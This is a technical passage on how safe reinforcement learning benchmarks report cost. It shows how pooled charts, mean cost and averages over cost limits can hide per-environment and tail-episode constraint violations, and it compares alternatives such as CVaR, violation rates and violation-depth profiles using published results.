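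There are about 11.7 billion ways to divide these 20 runs among four environments with five runs each, and all of them produce the same box plot. If k of N runs exceed the limit and an environment has m runs, the number of its runs that exceed the limit lies between max(0, k + m − N) and min(m, k). Here k = 8, N = 20 and m = 5, so Environment 4 could have anywhere from zero to five runs over the limit. Readers can't tell from the box plot that k is 8. Since the limit lies between the median and the upper quartile, they can work out only that between five and ten runs exceed it.

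If a pooled chart shows the highest cost and it is below the limit, we can still conclude that every run in every environment met the limit. If the highest cost is above the limit, the chart doesn't show which environment it came from.

The example is artificial, but published results contain a close match. Ji and colleagues tested two constrained algorithms called CPPO-PID and PCPO, among others, in 20 navigation environments. CPPO-PID adjusts its penalty in the same way as PPOPID in CRAX, and PCPO improves the reward first and then moves the policy back towards the constraint. From their table of normalised costs, we can calculate what a pooled box plot would show, and then what it would hide:

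| Cost ÷ limit | CPPO-PID | PCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Lower quartile | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Median | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Upper quartile | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Highest | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| All environments over the limit | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Goal environments over the limit | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Button environments over the limit | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Circle environments over the limit | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
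| Push environments over the limit | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The boxes for CPPO-PID and PCPO would look almost the same, and each algorithm exceeds the limit in 11 environments, but only six of those environments are the same for both. CPPO-PID mostly fails when the robot has to reach goals and PCPO when it has to press buttons, so a user with either task would have a clear preference. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because in three of the ten environments where only one algorithm exceeds the limit, it does so by 7% or less. In the other seven, the excess is at least 25%.

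### Reward and cost in separate boxes

Papers that report reward and cost separately often draw them in separate panels. This breaks the link between the two results of each run, even when all the runs come from one environment. Suppose two algorithms, C and D, have five runs each in the same environment, again with a limit of 25:

| Reward | C: cost of that run | D: cost of that run |
|---|---|---|
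| 0.2 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 10 |

Algorithms C and D have the same five rewards and the same five costs, so their box plots are identical. C earns its highest rewards in runs that break the cost limit, and its safe runs average a reward of only 0.4. D's highest-reward runs are also its safest, and its safe runs average 0.8. Safety Gym's rule, which puts meeting the limit before return, ranks D's best run far above C's, but readers can't apply that rule when reward and cost are plotted in separate boxes.

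Separate reward and cost results only bound the share of runs that do well on both. If a share p of runs meets the cost limit and a share r reaches some target reward, the share that does both lies between max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r). In the example, three of each algorithm's five runs meet the limit and three have a reward of at least 0.6, so between one and three runs must do both. C has one such run and D has three, which are the minimum and maximum possible.

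Weissgerber and colleagues describe the same loss in physiology, where researchers often measure each subject under two conditions. They constructed three datasets with nearly the same averages. In the first, every subject's value rises. In the second, the values don't change consistently, and in the third, some subjects seem to respond and others don't. Readers can't distinguish these patterns from a bar for each condition, but they can if a line connects each subject's two values.

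CPPO-PID's normalised rewards in the 20 navigation environments go up to 1.72, and it meets the cost limit in nine of them. Separate boxes for reward and cost would show that some rewards are high and nearly half of the costs are acceptable, but not that the six highest rewards all come from environments where it exceeds the limit. Where it stays within the limit, its highest reward is 0.35.

A scatter plot of reward against cost shows each episode's reward together with its cost. Liu and colleagues draw one for each of their offline datasets, with a point for every recorded episode, to show which combinations of reward and cost the data contain. But a scatter plot that pools environments can mislead, because the overall trend can be the reverse of the trend within each environment, which is known as Simpson's paradox. In another of Matejka and Fitzmaurice's constructed datasets, the two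 variables have a correlation of +0.81 overall but a negative correlation within every group.

The same reversal can easily occur with rewards and costs. Suppose three runs in one environment have rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and costs of 12, 11 and 10, while three runs in another have rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and costs of 32, 31 and 30. Within each environment, the runs with higher rewards are safer. But when the runs are pooled, the correlation between reward and cost is +0.92, and the algorithm appears to gain reward by taking risks. Readers need each run's environment label as well as its reward and cost to see the reversal.

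### Violin, strip and letter-value plots

Several alternatives to the box plot show much of what it hides. A strip plot, for example, draws every value as a dot, so it shows the sample size, any gaps and the whole tail. It works well for a few dozen runs, but with thousands of episodes the dots overlap too much to read.

A violin plot draws a smoothed curve of how densely the values lie, together with its mirror image. It can show several peaks, which a box plot hides. But the smoothing needs a reasonable amount of data. With five runs, the shape depends heavily on how much smoothing the software applies, and it may extend below zero even though costs cannot be negative. Like a box plot, a violin plot doesn't show how many values it represents unless the author plots them too.

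Letter-value plots, which Hofmann and colleagues designed for large datasets, extend the box plot with more boxes towards the tails. The innermost box still covers the middle half of the data. The next box is narrower and leaves out an eighth of the data on each side, the one after that leaves out a sixteenth, and so on. The boxes stop when too few points remain to estimate the next cutoff reliably, and the remaining values appear as separate points.

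Letter-value plots, which add boxes beyond the quartiles, suit the costs of episodes much better than the costs of runs. Hofmann and colleagues warn that estimates beyond the quartiles may be untrustworthy with fewer than 200 values. For normally distributed data, they calculate that estimating the outer sixteenth as precisely as a quartile takes 2.1 times as many values, and the outer 128th takes 9.1 times as many. Several extra boxes could therefore be useful to a researcher with 1,280 evaluation episodes in an environment, but they would add almost nothing for one with ten runs.

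The strip plots for algorithms A and B have dots in the same 20 places. Their violin plots, letter-value plots, histograms and performance profiles (curves showing the share of runs that exceed each score) are also identical. Like box plots, these charts depend only on the collection of values, so shuffling the labels doesn't change them.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) plots how cost builds up over 40 episodes for one policy per task, with a separate panel for each task. The locomotion policies have costs close to zero, while in the worst navigation episodes violations build up over much of the episode. A violin plot that pooled the tasks would show a long upper tail, but not that the tail consists of navigation episodes. Someone considering one of the locomotion policies would then see a risk that doesn't appear in that policy's episodes.

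The simplest fix is to restore the environment labels. If a strip plot colours its dots by environment, the difference between A and B is obvious. The chart is then no longer a pooled summary, because swapping two labels would change it. This works for four environments, but few readers could tell 24 colours apart.

### Pooled charts in published work

A limited search found no published safe reinforcement learning paper or open peer review that uses or criticises a box plot pooled over environments, so it is unclear how common such charts are. The case against them relies on the argument above and on evidence from other fields.

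The closest example is a bar chart by Ji and colleagues that combines 40 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks. One half compares the algorithms' rewards with PPO-Lagrangian's, and the other shows the proportion of costs in each category, from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian has larger shares than CPO in both extreme categories, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a sign that its cost swings more widely around the limit during training.

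They may well be right, since methods that adjust a penalty during training tend to overshoot. But the pooled proportions don't establish it, because an algorithm that was always very safe in some tasks and always very unsafe in others would also have large shares at both extremes, without swinging between them. Their table of final results suggests that differences between tasks could contribute. PPO-Lagrangian finished with no cost in four of the 20 navigation environments listed there, and with at least 1.9 times the limit in three others. Plots of cost over time in each task would distinguish between the two explanations.

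*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) charts normalised reward and cost separately for each task, with a line where the cost equals the limit, so readers can see which tasks an algorithm fails. But like other papers that follow the DSRL convention, it averages each task's results over three cost limits. The label-shuffling argument also applies to these limits, because readers can't tell whether a task's average cost comes from similar results at all three or from a failure at one of them.

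## The distribution of cost within one environment

Even when a paper reports each environment separately at a single cost limit, the mean cost doesn't show how cost varies between episodes. For example, with a limit of 25, a steady policy might have a cost of 20 in every episode, while a volatile policy has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 400 in the other 5%. Both have a mean of 20, so both meet the limit. If episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds one unit of cost, the steady policy is unsafe for 2% of the steps in every episode, while the volatile policy is unsafe for 40% of the steps in its bad episodes and none in the others.

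These two policies are the extremes that a mean of 20 allows. Costs can't be negative, so the average over the worst 5% of episodes is at most 20/0.05 = 400. It also can't be below 20. Most episodes can exceed the limit even when the mean is within it. For example, a policy with a cost of 26 in three quarters of its episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean of 19.5.

### What each measure tests

The mean cost tests the expected-cost constraint, E[C] ≤ d. Both policies pass with 5 to spare.

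A chance constraint limits how often episodes exceed the limit:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

Here P is the probability over episodes and δ is the share of violating episodes that the designer tolerates. The violation rate, which is the fraction of episodes with a cost above d, tests this constraint. It is 0 for the steady policy and 5% for the volatile one, so the volatile policy passes only if δ is at least 5%. The size of a violation does not affect the rate, which would still be 5% if the violating episodes had a cost of 26 instead of 400.

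Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes size into account. It is the mean cost of the worst α share of episodes, where α is the risk level. The exact definition, as given by Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, is the lowest value over all thresholds t of:

t + E[max(0, C − t)] / α

With α = 5%, the steady policy has a minimum of 20 at t = 20, where no episode exceeds the threshold. For the volatile policy, any t from 0 to 400 gives t + 0.05 × (400 − t)/0.05 = 400. A CVaR constraint requires CVaR to be at most d, so the steady policy passes and the volatile policy fails by 375. At α = 100%, CVaR equals the mean, and the volatile policy would pass at any α of 80% or more. Meeting a CVaR constraint also guarantees that the mean is at most d and that at most a share α of episodes exceed d.

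A common shortcut for computing CVaR can give a badly wrong value when many episodes have the same cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) defines CVaR as the mean of all values at or above the 1 − α quantile. For smooth distributions, this equals the mean of the worst α share of episodes. But 95% of the volatile policy's episodes cost 0, so its 95% quantile is 0 and the shortcut averages every episode, giving 20 instead of 400. The problem could easily come up in practice, because many safe policies have a large share of episodes at exactly zero. Sorting the episodes by cost and averaging the worst α share avoids it.

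Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes, which can hide differences between policies. Both of our policies are unsafe in 2% of their steps, so the mean cost over the worst 5% of steps is 0.4 for both. Per-step CVaR makes more sense for a quantity like speed, where the designer wants to limit how extreme it gets at any moment.

The violation magnitude is the average amount by which costs exceed the limit, taken over either violating episodes only or all episodes. The average over violating episodes is 375 for the volatile policy and undefined for the steady one, which has no violating episodes. The average over all episodes is 18.75 for the volatile policy and 0 for the steady one. It equals the average over violating episodes multiplied by the violation rate.

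Finally, some designers want no cost at all. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) requires that the probability of any unsafe event be zero, and reports the share of episodes with no cost. This measure reverses the ranking, because the volatile policy has no cost in 95% of episodes, while the steady policy has some cost in every episode.

| Measure | Steady policy | Volatile policy | Constraint it tests |
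|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 20 | 20 | E[C] ≤ d |
| Violation rate | 0% | 5% | P(C > d) ≤ δ |
| CVaR at α = 5% | 20 | 400 | CVaR ≤ d |
| Magnitude, violating episodes | Undefined | 375 | None without the violation rate |
| Magnitude, all episodes | 0 | 18.75 | A limit on the mean excess |
| Episodes with no cost | 0% | 95% | P(C > 0) = 0 |

### Disagreements in published results

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report mean costs and violation rates side by side. Their method, ADRC, adjusts the penalty on cost with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. They compare it with the older PID controller, using both PPO and TRPO as the underlying algorithm. These are the results for trained policies in Swimmer, a task with a speed limit:

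| Algorithm | Mean cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with ADRC | 16.77 | 14.16% |
| TRPO with ADRC | 19.03 | 12.16% |
| TRPO with PID | 21.34 | 37.85% |
| PPO with PID | 22.44 | 28.02% |

All four mean costs are below the limit of 25, but between an eighth and three eighths of episodes exceed it. The ADRC versions have lower means and fewer violations. Within both the ADRC pair and the pair without ADRC, though, the algorithm with the lower mean violates the limit more often.

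One algorithm can violate the cost limit more often than another but by a smaller amount. Zhang and colleagues also report costs over the whole of training. In AntCircle, where a legged robot runs in circles, 31% of episodes violated the limit under a Lagrangian version of the algorithm TD3, with a magnitude of 1.76, compared with 14% under PPO-Lagrangian, with a magnitude of 6.59.

Zhang and colleagues' formula for those magnitudes divides by the number of violating episodes, but their numbers fit an average over all episodes. In RacecarButton, for instance, TRPO-Lagrangian has a mean cost of 57.34, which is 32.34 above the limit of 25 that their tables imply. The mean excess over all episodes must be at least that large. If the reported magnitude of 33.07 covered only the 87% of episodes that violated the limit, the mean excess over all episodes would be about 29, which is impossible. If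 the magnitudes are instead averages over all episodes, a violating episode in AntCircle exceeded the limit by an average of about 6 under the TD3 method and about 47 under PPO-Lagrangian. A paper that reports a magnitude therefore needs to state which episodes it averages over, and its code should match.

The mean and the CVaR can also rank algorithms differently. Eckel and colleagues built a small task called Circle2D, in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but each step inside the circle incurs one unit of cost. The cost limit is 5, and at the hardest level both TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO exceed it. TRPO-Lagrangian has a steady policy that goes straight through the circle every time, so its mean cost and its CVaR at a risk level of 50% are both 9.00. CPO has a lower mean, 8.28, but a higher CVaR, 12.00.

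### The case for judging on the mean alone

CPO and the Lagrangian methods train against a limit on mean cost, so I think a long tail should not count against them in a test of the algorithm. The volatile policy solves the problem the designer posed, and a paper would be wrong to count it as a failed constraint because 5% of its episodes exceed 25.

But people also use benchmark results to choose between algorithms for their own tasks, and for that purpose it matters whether the mean cost is the right thing to limit. Wagner and colleagues consider limiting the mean appropriate for costs such as wear or resource use, but not where any cost is a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. Over 1,000 episodes, both of our policies accumulate a cost of about 20,000. The operator has little reason to prefer either if the cost is wear on replaceable parts, but only the steady policy is acceptable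 if one episode with a cost of 400 destroys the robot. A simulated hazard that adds one unit of cost per step could represent either kind of harm.

Reporting the tail of the cost distribution alongside the mean still lets readers check the mean against the limit. It requires no extra training because evaluation already produces a cost for every episode. The tail is most useful when several algorithms meet the limit, since the constraint no longer distinguishes between them.

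Two algorithms can have the same mean cost but different distributions of cost across episodes. In Wagner and colleagues' results for the hardest version of Point Goal, their algorithm SB-TRPO and the older PCPO both have a mean cost of 18, but SB-TRPO has no cost in 68% of episodes and PCPO in 81%. Dividing the mean by the share of episodes with some cost gives an average of about 56 per unsafe episode for SB-TRPO and about 95 for PCPO. So PCPO has fewer unsafe episodes, but their average cost is higher. PCPO also has a negative mean reward, so few people would choose it anyway. These figures are rough because the costs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 13 for PCPO.

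The mean determines the distribution of cost in a sample only when it is exactly zero, because every episode must then have had no cost. Lee and colleagues report a mean of 0.0 over the last ten episodes in each of four navigation tasks. That is a good result, but ten episodes are too few to rule out rare failures. The volatile policy would have ten cost-free episodes in a row about 60% of the time.

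### Spread over episodes and spread over runs

The closest published match to the volatile policy is probably CPPO-PID in Car Circle, again from Wagner and colleagues. It has no cost in 91% of episodes but a mean cost of 27, so its unsafe episodes have an average cost of about 300. These figures combine five training runs, and the standard deviation of the cost is 55, twice the mean. We can't tell from these averages whether every run produced a policy that occasionally fails badly, or four runs produced safe policies and one produced a bad one.

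To see why this matters, compare two sets of 20 runs. In the first set, every run produces the volatile policy. In the second, 19 runs produce a policy that never has any cost, and one produces a policy with a cost of 400 in every episode. If we pool the episodes, the two sets have the same distribution, with 95% at 0 and 5% at 400. With enough episodes per run to make sampling error negligible, the summaries are:

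| Summary | 20 volatile policies | 19 safe policies, 1 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all episodes | 20 | 20 |
| CVaR at 5%, all episodes pooled | 400 | 400 |
| CVaR at 5% within each run, then averaged over runs | 400 | 20 |
| Mean within each run, then CVaR at 5% over runs | 20 | 400 |

An engineer could deal with the second set by testing each policy and discarding the bad one, but the first set has no better policy to pick.

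The last row shows that averaging each run's episodes before computing other statistics removes the tail. Each volatile policy is reduced to a mean cost of 20, from which the episodes with a cost of 400 can't be recovered. A box plot, CVaR or violation rate computed from run means therefore can't show those episodes, however many runs it includes.

With a realistic number of episodes, noise in the run means can also be mistaken for a difference between policies. Suppose each run has 128 evaluation episodes, as in CRAX. The mean cost of a volatile policy would then have a standard deviation of about 7.7. About one run in five would have a mean above 25 and appear to break the constraint, even though all the policies are identical. The highest of ten run means would typically be a little over 30, which would look like a mild overshoot and would not reveal the episodes with a cost of 400.

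The remedy is to first compute the violation rate and CVaR from the episodes of each run, then show how they vary across runs. In the example, the CVaR is then 400 for every run in the first set, but for only one run out of 20 in the second.

### Unbroken runs of unsafe steps

Everything so far treats an episode as one total. But a cost of 20 could come from 20 brief contacts with a hazard or from 20 consecutive steps inside it, and Eckel and colleagues argue that the long violation is more harmful. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which they apply to training, not to the final policy:

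1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken series of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each rollout, which is the batch of episodes collected between two updates of the policy.
3. Average over the rollouts in each third of training. To focus on the worst behaviour, average only the highest ones, such as the top 10%.

They tested five algorithms on four levels of Circle2D and three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. At the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that constrains CVaR instead of the mean, both have a cost rate (total cost divided by steps) of 0.11 over training. Their EMCC values are quite different:

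| Part of training | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Episodes last at most 50 steps, so in a full-length episode the values for the last third correspond to about 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. By mean cost, however, WCSAC's final policy is safer, at 0.01 compared with 8.28 for CPO's. Both results can hold because behaving safely during training and ending with a safe policy are separate goals.

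Dividing by episode length helps when episodes can end early. A robot that falls over after a few steps has little time to accumulate cost, so its total looks low. In Hopper, where this happens, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower costs early in training than SAC-LB, a barrier-function method, but much shorter episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC for that period was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB.

One weakness of EMCC is that a policy can have a low value and still be consistently unsafe. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC (0.19) late in training at the hardest level of Circle2D because it takes the shortest path through the forbidden region. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

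The second weakness, which they do not discuss, is that the algorithms collect different numbers of episodes per rollout. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collect at least 10, and the other three collect only one. The highest of 10 values tends to be larger than a single value, so the measure is biased against CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO has a lower value than WCSAC despite this bias, which makes its advantage more convincing. But the bias casts doubt on another of their comparisons. In PointCircle, TRPO-Lagrangian has a value of 0.58 late in training against 0.21 for SAC-Lagrangian, even though SAC-Lagrangian has twice the cost rate. TRPO-Lagrangian collects 20 episodes per rollout there, which could explain part of the gap.

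### Recovery from violations during training

The cost rate also does not show how costs are spread over training. A run whose mean cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same rate as one whose mean cost stays at 25.

Belouadah and colleagues introduced two measures of cost-limit violations during training alongside their algorithm, CSPO. They divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps and compare the mean episodic cost of each epoch with the limit. The violation frequency is the share of epochs above the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. The time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the mean is back within the limit.

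In the Ant task, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian average almost the same number of violations, 122.6 and 122.0, but CSPO takes 5.2 epochs to recover and PPO-Lagrangian takes 14.0. The violation counts only make sense as numbers of epochs in violation, since 122 separate violations of 14 epochs each would not fit into a run of 500 epochs. Dividing them by the recovery times suggests about 24 short violations for CSPO and about 9 long ones for PPO-Lagrangian.

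The algorithms often rank differently on the two measures. In PointButton, CSPO has more violating epochs than PPO-Lagrangian (104.0 against 82.6) but recovers faster (3.7 epochs against 5.1). In HalfCheetah, APPO recovers in 3.2 epochs and CSPO in 8.2, but APPO has twice as many violating epochs. CSPO recovers fastest in six of the nine tasks and APPO in the other three.

Because both measures use epoch means, neither detects a rare bad episode. An epoch contains 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. If 19 of them have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 400, the mean is 20 and the epoch counts as safe. If two have a cost of 400, the mean is 40 and the epoch counts as a violation. A training run that produced the volatile policy in every epoch would therefore have a violation frequency of about 26%, although only 5% of its episodes violate the limit. It would also appear to recover from violations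 in one to two epochs, even though its policy never changed.

### Violation-depth profiles

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single number with a curve. Their violation-depth profile gives, for every amount b, the expected time that the agent spends with an accumulated cost of at least b. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ per step:

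Ω(b) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{Gₜ ≥ b} ]

Here Gₜ is the total cost up to step t, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The area under the curve, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals the discounted mean cost, so curves with different shapes can have the same mean.

This is easy to see for our two policies if we assume that all of an episode's cost arrives at the first step. After we multiply by 1 − γ, the steady policy's profile is a rectangle of height 1 and width 20, and the volatile policy's is a rectangle of height 0.05 and width 400. Both have an area of 20.

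Milosevic and colleagues computed profiles in eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks for policies trained without any constraint, and fitted an exponential curve to each. The fit has a starting height, which is at most about 100 if cost begins early in nearly every episode, and a depth scale, which describes how slowly the curve falls:

| Task | Starting height | Depth scale | Discounted mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
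| HalfCheetah | 80.8 | 96.5 | 80.1 |
| Ant | 76.9 | 51.6 | 38.4 |
| CarButton | 20.8 | 37.7 | 10.6 |
| PointPush | 2.8 | 89.9 | 4.8 |

HalfCheetah and PointPush have similar depth scales but very different heights. The fits suggest that costs in PointPush go about as deep as in HalfCheetah once they start, but only 11% of PointPush episodes had any. A reader who saw only the means would probably conclude that violations in PointPush are mild. However, Milosevic and colleagues treat the PointPush profile as inconclusive because so few episodes had costs.

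They use the profiles to predict where their own method will work. The method requires a minimum probability of "surviving" to a random time, rather than limiting the total cost. The agent survives a step of cost c with probability exp(−λc), where λ sets how severe the penalty is. This is a kind of chance constraint, and it treats our two policies very differently from CVaR, because further cost hardly matters once an episode has gone wrong. If all the cost falls at the first step and λ = 0.9, the value their training reaches on these tasks, the volatile policy survives with a probability of 95% and the steady policy with a probability close to zero.

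Milosevic and colleagues' theory implies that limiting survival is equivalent to limiting mean cost if the profile is exponential and starts at 100. Ant and HalfCheetah come closest to this profile, and both versions of the method finished there with mean costs below 2, against a limit of 25. CarButton's profile starts far below 100, and both versions finished with mean costs above 300. The clear cases fit the prediction, but they are few, and the criterion for a match is loose. For Hopper, whose profile starts at 62.5, Milosevic and colleagues report a match in their table and a mismatch in their text.

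## Results at several cost limits and risk levels

Whether a policy counts as safe depends on the cost limit d and, if the test uses CVaR, on α, the share of worst episodes that CVaR averages. Many researchers use one value for each. Others try several limits and then average the results, which can hide a failure just as averaging over environments can.

### Three meanings of "level of risk"

A phrase like "performance at different levels of risk" can refer to three different quantities:

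| Quantity | What it controls | How to make it stricter | What happens to a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level α | The share of worst episodes in the average | Lower α | Same episodes, higher CVaR |
| Cost limit d | The highest acceptable value | Lower d | Same episodes, harder to pass |
| Difficulty | The environment itself | Add hazards, for example | Different episodes, usually costlier |

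"Risk level" usually means α, as in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019). Tomilin and colleagues describe the adjustable cost limit in CRAX as a way to change a task's difficulty. A stricter limit does make reward harder to earn, but it doesn't move the hazards, so the same policy has the same costs.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested the effect of difficulty by training the same algorithm in PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, keeping the cost limit at 25 and the penalty on cost fixed. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, while the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. Each setting had only one run, and the result for two hazards did not fit the pattern, so the trend is only suggestive.

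### Opposite conventions for α

If α is the share of episodes averaged, starting from the worst, a lower α is more cautious, and α = 1 gives the ordinary mean. Some authors instead use α for the share of episodes they leave out, so a higher α is more cautious. An α of 0.95 therefore means the worst 95% of episodes under the first convention and the worst 5% under the second.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two conventions for the risk level α. One formula averages the worst α share of costs, while another averages the costs above the α quantile, which are the worst 1 − α share. The two conventions agree only at α = 0.5.

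*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) tests its constraint against CVaR at a chosen α. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) runs the algorithm at α = 0.9, which it calls "almost risk-neutral", so α must be the share of worst episodes that CVaR averages over. A reader who takes α to be the quantile level would mistake 0.9 for a cautious setting.

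The choice of convention can determine whether a policy meets a cost limit. The volatile policy from the previous section has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 400 in the rest. At α = 0.9, its CVaR under the first convention is the mean of the worst 90% of episodes, about 22 (20/0.9), which meets a limit of 25. Under the second convention, it is the mean of the worst 10% of episodes, 200, which exceeds the limit. Authors can avoid this confusion by writing "the worst 10% of episodes" next to the symbol.

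### Averages over three limits

Liu and colleagues evaluate each offline algorithm at cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. They point out that earlier studies tested a single limit, which does not show how well an algorithm adapts to different safety requirements. They count an algorithm as safe in a task if its cost ratio, averaged over the three limits, is below 1.

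This average can hide a failure at the strictest limit. Suppose a policy has a mean cost of 17 at every limit. Under limits of 10, 20 and 40, its cost-to-limit ratios are 1.7, 0.85 and 0.425. They average 0.99, so the policy counts as safe although it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%.

If a policy behaves the same at every limit, its average ratio of cost to limit is its mean cost divided by the harmonic mean of the limits. The harmonic mean of 10, 20 and 40 is 3/(1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40), or about 17.1. Such a policy with a mean cost between 10 and 17.1 therefore has an average ratio below 1 but exceeds the strictest limit. For limits of 20, 40 and 80, the range is 20 to 34.3.

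Published results contain examples. BC-All, which imitates all the recorded episodes, ignores the limit, so we can work backwards from its average ratio to its mean cost. Liu and colleagues' table puts it below 1 in seven of 38 tasks. In four of the seven, its cost appears to exceed the strictest limit:

| Task | Published average ratio | Implied mean cost | Implied ratio at the limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
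| PointGoal1 | 0.95 | 32.6 | 1.63 |
| PointPush2 | 0.91 | 31.2 | 1.56 |
| CarPush2 | 0.90 | 30.9 | 1.54 |
| PointPush1 | 0.61 | 20.9 | 1.05 |

The calculation assumes that BC-All had the same mean cost in all three evaluations. Chance differences between the evaluations could reverse the result for PointPush1, but probably not for the other three environments.

When an algorithm adjusts its behavior to the cost limit, readers can't recover its result at each limit from the average. The ratio of cost to limit at one limit can be up to three times the average, so only an average of 1/3 or less guarantees that the algorithm met all three limits. CDT, a sequence model that takes the limit as an input, has an average below 1 in 14 of the 29 Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, but the average is 1/3 or less in only two of them. CDT may also have met every limit in the other 12, but readers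 can't tell from the averages.

### Sweeps over the cost limit

In theory, loosening the cost limit never reduces the best achievable return, and each further equal increase in the limit adds no more return than the one before. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between the best policy for a limit of 15 and the best policy for a limit of 35. Its mean cost is at most 25, and its mean return is halfway between those of the two policies. The best return at a limit of 25 is therefore at least that high, so raising the limit from 25 to 35 adds no more return than raising it from 15 to 25.

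Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to each limit, and lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

A much larger study by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers four navigation and four velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They first trained PPO with 25 fixed values of the penalty λ, from 0.1 to 10, to find how much return is achievable at each level of cost. They then compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task: the best fixed value from the sweep, the update in PPO-Lagrangian, and the PID controller in CPPO-PID. They trained each combination ten times for 35 million steps, for 2,480 runs in total.

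Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 had very different effects on PPO-Lagrangian in the four navigation tasks:

| Task | Return at d = 25 | Return at d = 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 41.8 | 42.4 | +2% |
| PointGoal1 | 22.8 | 6.6 | −71% |
| PointPush1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | −87% |
| PointButton1 | 5.6 | 0.5 | −92% |

PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was within the limit of 10 in all four tasks. At the limit of 25, it exceeded the limit by 1% to 7% in every task except PointCircle1. Results at 25 alone would not show that a stricter limit barely reduces the return in PointCircle1 but removes nearly all of it in PointButton1.

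In the velocity tasks, Spoor and colleagues compared cost limits of 25 and 400. PPO-Lagrangian's return in Hopper was 1,683 at both limits, although its mean cost rose from 25 to 358. In Ant, its return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 under the looser limit. The Ant policies trained under the stricter limit had a mean cost of 28, well within the looser limit, so the drop comes from training rather than the task. Ant returns under the looser limit also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,055.

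The method with the highest return among those whose mean cost met the limit differed between the two limits in six of the eight tasks. In PointPush1, for example, PPO-Lagrangian was best at 10 because it was the only method that met the limit, and CPPO-PID was best at 25. Only Walker2d had the same best method at both limits. In PointGoal1, no method met the limit of 25, though two exceeded it by only about 2%. Some of the changes in best method are probably noise. In PointCircle1 at a limit of 25, CPPO-PID led with a return of 46.1 against 45.2 for the fixed penalty, with standard deviations of about 1.

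The sweep over fixed penalties helps explain why cost limits matter much more in some tasks than in others. In PointCircle1, return rises steeply until cost reaches about 20 and hardly at all after that. In PointButton1, return rises with cost at a fairly constant rate. In Hopper, it rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, slowly between 25 and 300, and then steeply again.

The Hopper curve can't be the best achievable one, because its gains in reward shrink and then grow as cost rises. Choosing at random between a policy just below a cost of 300 and one well above it would give a higher average reward than the policies in between. The curve's shape must partly reflect the policies PPO learned or the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied. They also report that early results with SAC, a different training algorithm, gave differently shaped curves, so a sweep's results depend on the algorithm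 as well as the task.

### One limit for every task, or one for each

A uniform cost limit is simple and stops researchers from choosing a flattering limit for each task, but it is easier to meet in some tasks than in others. In CRAX, unconstrained PPO ignores cost but still finishes within the limit of 25 in Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway at Level 1, so it counts as safe in 25% of the Level 1 environments. Comparing safe algorithms in those two tasks amounts to comparing their rewards.

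A cost limit can also be so strict that little reward is left to compare. At a limit of 10 in PointButton1, PPO-Lagrangian is the only one of Spoor and colleagues' three methods that meets it, and its return is just 0.5, only slightly more than an algorithm that did nothing useful would get.

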